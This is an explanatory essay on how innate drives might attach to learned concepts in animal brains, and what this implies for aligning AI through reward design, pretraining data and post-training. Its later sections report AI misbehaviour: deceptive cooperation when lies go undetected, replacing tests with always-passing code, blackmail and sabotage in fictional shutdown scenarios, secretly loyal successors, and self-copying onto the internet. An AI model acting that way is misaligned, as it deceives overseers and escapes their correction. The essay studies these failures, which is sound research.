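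Turner argued that the same obstacle limits what a genome can do:

1. People learn concepts such as death from experience, probably in the cortex, where the detailed connections start out largely random.
2. The neurons that come to represent a concept therefore differ from person to person. Even the broad area that processes language varies.
3. A circuit that forms before learning can connect only to neurons whose place and role are predictable.
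4. The genome therefore cannot specify a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

The same reasoning applies to thoughts about being scammed, seeking power or another person's status, but not to the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so a genome could connect a simple detector for cute faces to them and make the sight rewarding. Turner claimed only that no innate circuit can detect the thought of death, and did not deny that the genome helps to produce the concept by building a brain that can learn it.

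Turner set out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- AI designers can solve the problem of locating a learned concept, and evolution has already solved it.
- Evolution solved it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- The genome cannot directly address most of the interesting things that people think about.

Turner considered the last of these the most likely. More than one could be true, however, because evolution could have produced a way for the genome to refer to a few important concepts but not the rest.

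A genome could refer to a learned concept if the concept formed in the same relative place in everyone's brain. If neurons that detect edges always form in one area and those that detect shapes always form in another, the concept of a person might form at a predictable distance from both. Turner objected that the cortex of people born blind is organized very differently, so an innate circuit connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them. They should then care less about other people. Because they do care about others, Turner concluded that such a circuit either does not exist or does not explain why people care.

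This is a good argument against a single circuit tied to one place, but it is less effective against several circuits that can substitute for one another. A commenter also objected that differences in how a blind person's cortex is organized do not show that the concept of a person has moved.

Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 Turner lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of instinct. The critique is a weak reason for the change, because Kuo's account of pecking concerns how a movement develops, and a chick doesn't need a concept to peck.

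Death may not be the best test of the argument either, since several of Turner's critics doubt that humans have an innate fear of death as an idea. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner, pointed out that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. If the fear were innate and required only the concept, children should become afraid as soon as they understood it. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from young children, who endanger themselves with no sign of fear, as one would expect if an innate fear depended on a concept they had not yet formed.

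### Using a cue to pick out a concept

An innate circuit might not need to be in the right place if it could select the right concept another way. One commenter imagined a genome that somehow encoded ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten would probably be the one for trees. Turner accepted that such schemes were possible in principle but expected most to fail in practice.

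Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, proposed a more biological version called *proxy matching*. In this proposal, the genome specifies a crude circuit that tends to be active at the same time as the right learned circuit during some critical period, and the learned circuit then gradually takes over. The crude circuit only has to distinguish the learned concept from the alternatives at one stage of development, not match the finished concept. Cannell thinks evolution must have solved Turner's problem many times, because learned circuits would have been useless to animals unless they worked with the innate ones.

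Suppose, for example, that a chick has an innate detector for large moving things. The neurons that are coming to represent the hen are active 90% of the time when the detector is active and 10% of the time when it is not. The neurons that represent the straw in the nest are active 80% of the time in either case. If connections to the approach circuit strengthen according to the difference, then

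hen: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

straw: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The chick comes to approach the hen and not the straw, although its genome does not specify which neurons will represent either. If a researcher replaces the hen with a red box, the box gets the 0.8 instead. Cannell regards such mistakes as evidence for proxy matching, because a circuit that detected mothers directly would not make them.

Turner replied that imprinting relies on direct sensory cues, so it is not an example of information inaccessible to the genome. It is harder to name a cue for an abstract idea. Turner asked what cue could identify the thought "someone is cheating me" reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

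Cannell claimed only that the process is reasonably reliable in a normal early environment, and suggested that complicated cases could develop in steps. For jealousy, simple cues would first attach attraction to a particular person, which would keep attention on that person. Other cues, such as eye contact, smiles and tone of voice, could then mark when that person is attracted to someone else. This is plausible, but Cannell offered little evidence beyond mistakes that a cue-based system might make, such as people getting angry at inanimate objects.

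Turner and Cannell are both right about chicks, because they describe different stages. A chick that has seen nothing responds only to cues, but once it has imprinted, its approach depends on a learned representation in the IMM. Bateson and Horn's computer model already connected the two stages much as Cannell describes.

How far the method extends remains in dispute. Part of the disagreement is about the word "direct", since, as Ngo noted, a method that one person calls "roundabout" may count as "direct" specification to someone else.

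### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thinks Turner was wrong to treat the eyes and ears as the genome's main point of contact with the learning brain. Animals were regulating their energy, avoiding danger and finding mates long before any had a cortex. Even organisms without neurons do some of this. So by the time more flexible learning evolved, the genome already specified many control circuits with their own goals.

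Kulveit argues that evolution connected the newer parts of the brain to these circuits mainly through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals such as hunger or a racing heart. A concept that helps predict such a signal becomes tied to the older circuit as it forms, so no separate mechanism has to find it afterward. For instance, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the body's old fear and fight responses.

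Turner agreed that some of this probably happens but asked how anyone knew that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The example of the armed stranger does not answer this, because it shows that a thought can trigger a bodily response but does not explain how the two became connected.

Taste aversion is better evidence for Kulveit. Sickness is an innate signal from inside the body, and a rat can connect it to almost any new flavor. In Zimmerman's mice, the signal reactivated whichever amygdala neurons had responded to the flavor, so the genome did not have to specify them. But an animal senses flavor directly, and the genome can use this method to refer only to concepts that help predict a change in the body. The idea of a fair trial may have no reliable bodily signal, or may have different ones for different people.

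### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed the most detailed account of how innate circuits and learned concepts might connect. He accepts Turner's main premise that the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a concept.

In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series on AI modeled on the brain, Byrnes divides the brain by how its parts get their content. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The genome sets this subsystem's overall layout and learning rules, but the subsystem's output is useless to the animal until it has learned something. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains specific innate rules, such as producing goosebumps in the cold, and sends the learning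 subsystem rewards and other training signals.

This division would explain why mammals process vision in both the superior colliculus and the visual cortex. The superior colliculus can hold innate detectors, such as the mouse's detector for a growing dark disk, while the visual cortex learns patterns specific to each animal's surroundings.

A set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls *Thought Assessors*, links the two subsystems. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts one particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as arousal, crying or goosebumps. It learns by comparing its prediction with the reaction that occurs and adjusting its connections when the two differ. The genome can specify which reaction each Thought Assessor predicts and where its output goes, while learning determines which concepts affect the prediction.

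The web version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint by Byrnes, explains how a fear of spiders could spread from a sight to an idea:

1. An innate detector, probably in or near the superior colliculus, responds to a small skittering shape. It makes the person jittery and draws their attention to the spider.
2. The cortex now represents the spider instead of whatever the person was daydreaming about.
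3. The Thought Assessor for arousal failed to predict the reaction, so its connections from the neurons that represent the spider strengthen.
4. Later, somebody says that there is a spider behind the person. The words activate many of the same neurons, and the Thought Assessor predicts arousal. The brainstem acts on the prediction, although the person has seen nothing.

The learning rule that Stussi fitted to human fear can put numbers on this. Suppose that the prediction starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each sighting produces an arousal of 1. After three sightings the prediction is

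0 → 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.875.

If the spoken warning activates the spider neurons 80% as strongly as the sight does, predicted arousal is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, which may be enough to make the person jump. Byrnes proposes that this Thought Assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, because otherwise they might learn to feel jittery about a daydream.

Spiders are a questionable example, because the human evidence on snakes supports innate attention more than innate fear. But the mechanism works with any innate reaction, including a mouse's escape from a looming disk.

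### Reacting to what someone else feels

A spider can trigger an innate detector the first time an animal encounters one, but an idea such as "my friend thinks I'm stupid" has no obvious sensory cue and can still hurt immediately. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026 version) treats this as a *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how learned patterns with no innate labels come to trigger the right innate reactions.

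An earlier essay in the series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, suggests a starting point. Suppose one of a person's Thought Assessors has learned to predict when that person will cringe, for instance because someone is about to punch them in the stomach. The neurons that represent "my stomach" and "his stomach" partly overlap, so watching another man get punched there produces a weaker prediction of a cringe. That prediction contains information about what he feels.

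The brain must also distinguish another person's pain from the observer's own. Byrnes proposes an innate signal that turns on when a person sees, hears or thinks about someone else. This signal reduces attention to the person's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The steering subsystem can then treat the predicted feeling as information about the other person and apply an innate rule, for example that a friend's pleasure is pleasant and an enemy's is unpleasant.

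Byrnes thinks the same rule could also make people want their friends' approval. People often react most strongly to someone who has just made eye contact with them, and at that moment the other person is usually thinking about them. People would therefore learn to seek situations in which a friend is pleased with them in particular. If Byrnes is right, they don't need an innate detector for approval.

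The proposal is easier to test because it implies that innate social reactions should respond to what another person seems to feel but not directly to what that person sees or believes. If a friend is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem has no innate rule that responds to the saxophone. Byrnes suggests starting a test by finding an innate face detector in the brainstem and tracing its signals. The cells that receive them would be candidates for the "thinking of someone else" signal.

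Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors, but calls the particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best." The account of imprinting shows why this caution is sensible. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector trains a Thought Assessor for "mother" between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, and that learning then stops for good. But chicks, at least, can later become attached to a second object, and they sometimes regain their attachment to the first. Byrnes acknowledges not having read the imprinting literature deeply, and could easily correct the account by having learning end less abruptly.

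The face-selective neurons in Kobylkov's chicks may also be a problem for the theory. The chicks had never seen a face, yet the neurons were in a part of the forebrain that Byrnes would probably assign to learning. The finding does not refute the theory, because the neurons could still be receiving their information from an innate detector elsewhere.

### What cell types can show

Counts of cell types provide some of the evidence for the two subsystems. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, in which Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory, cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types.

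Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, develop the argument with several atlases that classify mouse neurons by the genes they use. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of the same cell types repeated many times. Most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have specialized types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

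number of cell types = constant × (number of neurons)ᵏ.

Chen and Macosko find that *k* is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. If *k* were 0.25, for example, a region with 16 times as many neurons would have only twice as many types. If *k* were 1.25, it would have 32 times as many types. They interpret this to mean that a learning system can grow by repeating the same parts, whereas each innate rule needs its own inputs and outputs and often its own cells.

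Byrnes's division would predict this pattern, but other explanations are possible. The brainstem controls breathing and swallowing, which would require specialized cells whether or not it also trained the cortex. The thalamus is among the regions with the most cell types, yet Chen and Macosko don't list it as a steering region. The atlases describe mice, and counting cell types can't show whether any neuron acts as a Thought Assessor. The interpretation also isn't independent of the theory, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help during the writing.

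Other findings suggest that the brain has suitable training signals. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that activity in the mouse hypothalamus may encode the intensity and duration of an emotional state. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. That arrangement could train many predictors separately. But Marblestone concludes in Asterisk that the theory is "far from validated in its details," and expects testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

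### Miller's objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks Turner's argument would rule out too much. No mechanism copies the design of a finished spine or heart back into the genome, but evolution produced both just by keeping the genetic variants that worked. In Miller's view, people's inability to imagine how a genome could encode a fear of death is no evidence that it doesn't.

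The comparison doesn't address Turner's point, because a spine develops in a predictable place without the animal learning anything. Turner agreed that evolution selects for behavior that avoids death. The question is what kind of circuit selection can produce when the relevant concept forms only through experience. But Miller is right that evolution can find solutions nobody would think of, which is a reason to treat Turner's 3% as only a guess.

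Miller's main evidence is that human values are heritable. *The heritability of human values* was Miller's 2022 response to *shard theory*, Turner and Pope's view that people learn their values under the influence of fairly simple innate rewards. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values had a heritability of about 0.4, and studies had also found genetic influences on religious belief, moral judgment and preferences in a partner. The heritability of many behavioral traits also rises with age. Miller argued that it should fall if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

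Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes affect values, not how much, and that Pope had expected a figure of about half anyway. Innate rewards also continue to operate throughout life, which Byrnes used to explain the rise with age. A child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never encounter them, whereas an adult has had years to find ideas that suit their temperament.

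Genes can also affect a trait indirectly. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is. Turner's example was mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain parts of the brain learn, or how their neurons are first connected.

Heritability reveals little about mechanism. In Mets and Brainard's study, all the finches learned their songs, but the heritability of their song tempo depended on whether a computer or a live bird taught them. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they can miss values that everyone there has learned.

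One commenter objected that heritability could not support the conclusion Miller drew from it, but had no better measure to offer when Miller asked for one. Another commenter had suggested looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is on how people think about one thing, such as seeking power. Such a gene would be better evidence that the genome can influence a particular concept. But Miller notes that most traits depend on many genes and that each gene affects many traits, so such a gene may be hard to find even if he is right.

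Miller's evidence counts strongly against the view that everyone starts with the same innate rewards and differs only through experience, but Turner, Pope and Byrnes do not hold that view. The evidence does not show that any gene produces a detector for a political or moral idea.

### Cues and concepts in the animal cases

An innate reaction may respond only to a cue, or it may come to depend on something the animal has learned. Experimenters can tell which by separating the cue from the learned thing and seeing which one the animal follows.

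| Case | What the innate part responds to | What can control the reaction after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mice and looming disks | A growing dark shape | The same cue, though mice can learn to ignore it |
| Chicks and hens | A head-like shape or animal-like movement | The features of one hen |
| Cowbirds | The chatter call | The look of the bird that came with the call |
| Rats and food | Sickness | A particular flavor |
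| Monkeys and snakes | A companion's fear, and perhaps scales or shape | The sight of a snake |
| Songbirds | A match between the bird's voice and its memory | A particular tutor's song |

No one has shown that any of these animals has an innate detector for a concept it has yet to learn, so the cases support the narrow form of Turner's claim. A cue alone triggers the looming response. In the other five cases, something the animal has learned comes to control an innate reaction or reward, the kind of connection that Cannell, Kulveit and Byrnes describe. The monkeys are the least certain case, because their fear of snakes could depend on a simple visual feature such as scales rather than on a concept of a snake.

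The songbird comes closest to having an innate process that refers to learned content. Its internal score for its own singing depends on a tutor's song that could not have been in its genome. Marblestone's untested suggestion is that the bird first learns something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches its tutor's, then uses that to train its singing.

Evidence from songbirds and chicks also suggests that Turner's third step is too strict. Researchers can't predict which neurons will represent a chick's mother, but they can predict that many of them will be in the IMM. If a genome can direct connections to a region, learning can select among the neurons there. This is easier for a chick's memory of its mother or a bird's memory of a song, because specialized regions help form those memories. But the human idea of betrayal may draw on many parts of the cortex.

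An animal can see, hear or taste all the learned things in the table. The nearest case to an abstract idea is kinship in humans. In the study by Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, one cue to a younger sibling was having seen one's own mother care for the baby. No simple detector in the eye could recognize that scene, because a child must first learn who its mother is. An early attachment to the mother could supply that knowledge, and her care for a baby could then mark the baby as a sibling. This would resemble the chain Cannell proposed for jealousy, but the sibling study was correlational and did not test how the brain makes the connection.

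## What can be fixed in an AI before it is trained

Turner's argument about the genome began with designers who want an AI to value trees but can't tell where in its network the concept of a tree will form. Before training, those designers still choose the network's *architecture*, meaning how its units are arranged and which can connect to which. They also set the starting weights, write any reward function, and choose the training data.

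| Designer's choice | Nearest counterpart in animals | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The brain's layout of regions and pathways | Most networks repeat a few kinds of unit, while a brain also has many specialized circuits |
| Starting weights | Innate wiring, such as the mouse's escape circuit | Starting weights are usually random or come from earlier learning |
| Reward function | Innate drives, or the songbird's internal score | Most reward functions respond only to what an AI does, while the brain's may also respond to thoughts |
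| Data | What a young animal encounters, such as a hen beside the nest | A designer can choose every item, while a genome can only bias attention and timing |

Architecture alone does little to determine what goals a system will have. In Asterisk, Marblestone points out that the learning parts of human and squirrel brains have much the same structure, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another. He attributes the difference to the signals that train those parts.

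Starting weights are the closest match to innate behavior, because a network with the right weights can perform a task before any training of its own. But somebody has to find those weights, and nobody knows how to write down the weights for honesty. Shuvaev and colleagues' compact "genome" produced networks that recognized digits immediately, but finding that genome took hundreds of rounds of training larger networks on digits.

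That leaves the reward function and the data. Their relative importance depends on how the system acquires its concepts.

### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to eventually learn this way, building its concepts from scratch as he thinks the cortex does. In *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he uses the game-playing system AlphaZero to show how much depends on one line of code. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, such a system can become superhuman at the board game Othello. Swapping the signs makes it just as good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

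A program can easily check who won a game, but it cannot check so easily whether an AI is honest. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack*, Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose that a lie gains an AI 10 points and costs it 20 if someone detects it. Then

average payoff of lying = 10 − 20 × chance of getting caught.

If people catch 60% of an AI's lies, lying averages −2 points and training discourages it. If the AI gets better at hiding its lies and people catch only 10%, lying averages +8 and the same reward function encourages it. Byrnes concludes that almost all reward functions now in use would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. His conclusion rests on argument, not experiment, and applies mainly to systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement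 learning.

Getting caught is a proxy cue for lying, much as a head-like shape is a proxy cue for a hen. A chick with no hen nearby may become attached to a red box, and an AI could make a similar mistake if the cue stopped matching what it stood for. An AI may also be able to produce the cue on its own. For example, an AI that gets points when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Researchers call this *specification gaming*.

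An agent can also learn goals that differ from its reward function, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things more than the innate reward it would trigger in the brain. Some people with alcoholism take a medicine to change how their body responds to alcohol. These choices are good for the people who make them, but they also show that a designer who knows an agent's reward function can't be sure what the agent will want.

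### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Most people don't betray an absent friend whenever they could get away with it. Byrnes suggests this is because the human reward function can respond to thoughts as well as events, through learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors. In his account, a predictor learns when innate detectors for faces, voices and touch respond to another person's presence. Its learning pauses when nobody is there, but it still responds to the thought of a person.

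Pausing learning while the friend is away would keep the thought of hurting the friend as unpleasant as before. A prediction that keeps failing fades, as people's fear of shocks did when the shocks stopped. If learning continued during the friend's absence, each betrayal without visible distress would make the next one easier. A chick's sensitive period also protects early learning, but it depends on age and experience, whereas this pause would depend on whether the friend is present.

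A designer could build similar pauses in learning into an AI, but would have to decide when to use them. If learning never pauses, the agent may come to fit its reward function so closely that it exploits every flaw, for example by kidnapping people's families to extort good ratings. If learning pauses too soon, the agent may keep whatever it happened to want at the time. Byrnes does not claim to have solved this problem.

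*Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-Like Social Drives* (July 2026) considers what would happen if designers gave an AI two human drives. *Sympathy Reward* would reward the AI for thinking that people are happy, and *Approval Reward* for thinking that they approve of it. The design would leave out the human tendency to enjoy an enemy's suffering.

Sympathy alone could be disastrous in a powerful AI, which might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. A desire for approval could restrain the AI by giving it a self-image it wants to live up to. But the AI could also learn from approval to *seem* honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across and may never discover whether it told the truth. Byrnes therefore suggests another possible route to honesty, an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks made him take pride in being accurate and clear. He acknowledges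 that this sounds convoluted, and his main evidence is his own temperament.

These drives would also need some way to recognize people. An AI that relied on cues such as faces and voices might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears or be indifferent to people it failed to recognize. The drives would need the right strengths as well. Evolution could adjust the oldfield mouse's threshold for fleeing over many generations, but Byrnes sees no way to calculate the right amount of sympathy in advance. Testing different amounts could also mislead designers, since an AI that learned compassion among other AIs might not extend it to humans.

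A simple cue can still help an artificial system learn more than one useful concept. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for the moment when one object makes another move. The model labels the likely mover as a hand, although it might give a mechanical gripper the same label. If it can also detect faces, it can then learn to judge where someone is looking, because people tend to look toward hands.

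For human emotions, Byrnes currently leans toward a method that evolution could not use. An AI would watch a lot of video and form its own concepts of what people feel. Programmers would then find and label those concepts in its network so that the reward function could respond to the concepts.

*My AGI Safety Research* (2025) describes Byrnes's two general approaches to alignment, which are working on the reward function and giving an AI particular desires directly. He is now much more pessimistic about the second approach. Developers of language models have an advantage with it because they can describe in words the desires they want the AI to have.

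### What a language model reads about AI

A language model forms concepts of trees, honesty and blackmail during *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later, in *post-training*, developers use example conversations and reinforcement learning to shape how it behaves as an assistant. They can then refer to honesty by using the word, because the text activates whatever the network has learned about honesty. This avoids much of Turner's problem, although a model can know what honesty means without being honest.

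The tendencies a model acquires in pretraining affect its later training somewhat as an animal's predispositions affect its learning. But the model learned these tendencies from text, so they are not innate in the sense used here, and designers can change them by changing the text.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four language models to measure how much the discussion of AI in a model's training text affects its behavior. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs acted well in one model's documents and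 badly in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

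| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Each model was given the options in both orders, so one that always picked the first would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% are close to that and may partly reflect the lack of a consistent preference. Adding more bad examples also made no difference on questions without matching documents. Filtering out discussion of AI helped, but it removed good examples along with bad ones.

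All four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on additional examples of bad behavior behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

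The researchers found no sign of an early sensitive period. In one comparison after post-training, a model that had read the good examples throughout pretraining chose the bad option 13.2% of the time. A model that had read them only in the last 1% of training before post-training chose it 15.2% of the time, although it had seen about a tenth as many. Measured before post-training, late examples had a larger effect than examples spread throughout.

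These models answered multiple-choice questions and did not act on their own. The researchers had the resources for only one full training run for each kind of text. The good examples did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which later training on a narrow kind of harmful behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The added documents reduced average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

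### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has tested similar methods on Claude, its language model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could try blackmail. In others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

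The researchers blame a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which had been ordinary chat, whereas in these scenarios Claude could act on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

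They tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it then misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
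| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped only a little unless the AI also explained its reasons. Training on advice to users who faced dilemmas worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI took no action itself. For the best version, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself.

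The advice also improved results on a broader set of automated tests, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on other kinds of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

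In another experiment, before teaching a model to converse, the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs to change how it predicts AIs will behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

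The documents did not fully change the model's self-concept. It gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewarded cheating. A language model can therefore start with good tendencies and still have the problem Byrnes describes.

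Seven months later, a colleague gave a less encouraging summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training carried over badly. But it is a reason not to assume that the advice and the stories will work much beyond the tests so far.

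### Where design differs from evolution

Designers can give a system far more information than a genome can hold. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens, to show models how AIs do and don't behave. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 44 gigabytes of text, almost 60 times the capacity of the human genome. The genomic bottleneck is one reason animals rely on simple cues, but designers don't face it and can label thousands of examples of whatever they have in mind.

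Researchers can also look inside a model after training. Lindsey's team examines models' internal activity to detect misbehavior and investigate its causes. This is becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Natural selection, by contrast, acts only on the results of what a brain does.

If a model turns out badly, designers can retrain it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip, so it could run about 670 trials in the two weeks it takes to breed a generation of fruit flies. The best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, existing tests could measure all ten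 kinds of misbehavior.

Evolution's advantage was that it tested whole animals in the environments where they lived, over an enormous number of generations, and could continue even when most of them died. A mouse that is slow to flee from a hawk dies, but other mice survive to pass on a faster response. Designers test models mostly in artificial situations, and some failures might leave no chance to try again. Byrnes's example is an AI that copies itself onto the internet, which the reward function could penalize only after it was too late.

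### Whether innate drives are a useful model for AI

The case for studying innate drives is strongest if future AI works as Byrnes expects. Like a brain, an agent that learned everything through reinforcement would begin without labeled concepts, so its designers would have to connect its rewards to concepts it had not yet formed. The human brain is one learning system that often ends up caring about others. An AI would not have a human body or childhood, so designers couldn't simply copy the brain's drives, but they might learn from how those drives work.

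Byrnes does not think today's language models are this kind of system. In the title of a July 2026 post, he describes them as "(still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL" (reinforcement learning). He considers them much easier to align than the agents he has in mind, but warns in *Foom & Doom 2* that many of the reasons for optimism about them apply less and less over time.

One objection is that such agents may never replace language models. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory, grants that it has little relevance to AI safety if sufficiently large language models are enough for general intelligence. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help with an artificial superintelligence. Byrnes is betting that language models will stop improving before they can run the world by themselves, but he conceded in *My AGI Safety Research*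 that they had not plateaued by the end of 2025. They continued to improve through 2026.

Language models and agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning are not completely separate, because developers also use reinforcement learning on language models. Kutasov and colleagues note that laboratories are rapidly expanding this training, and that developers can no longer safely assume ordinary safety training will carry over to the new tasks. A reward for passing tests can teach either kind of system to tamper with the tests. The animal cases are relevant to both, since they show what happens when a cue and the thing it normally accompanies no longer occur together. They are less relevant to how a language model connects a disposition to a concept such as honesty, because no animal other than humans learns what honesty is by reading about it.
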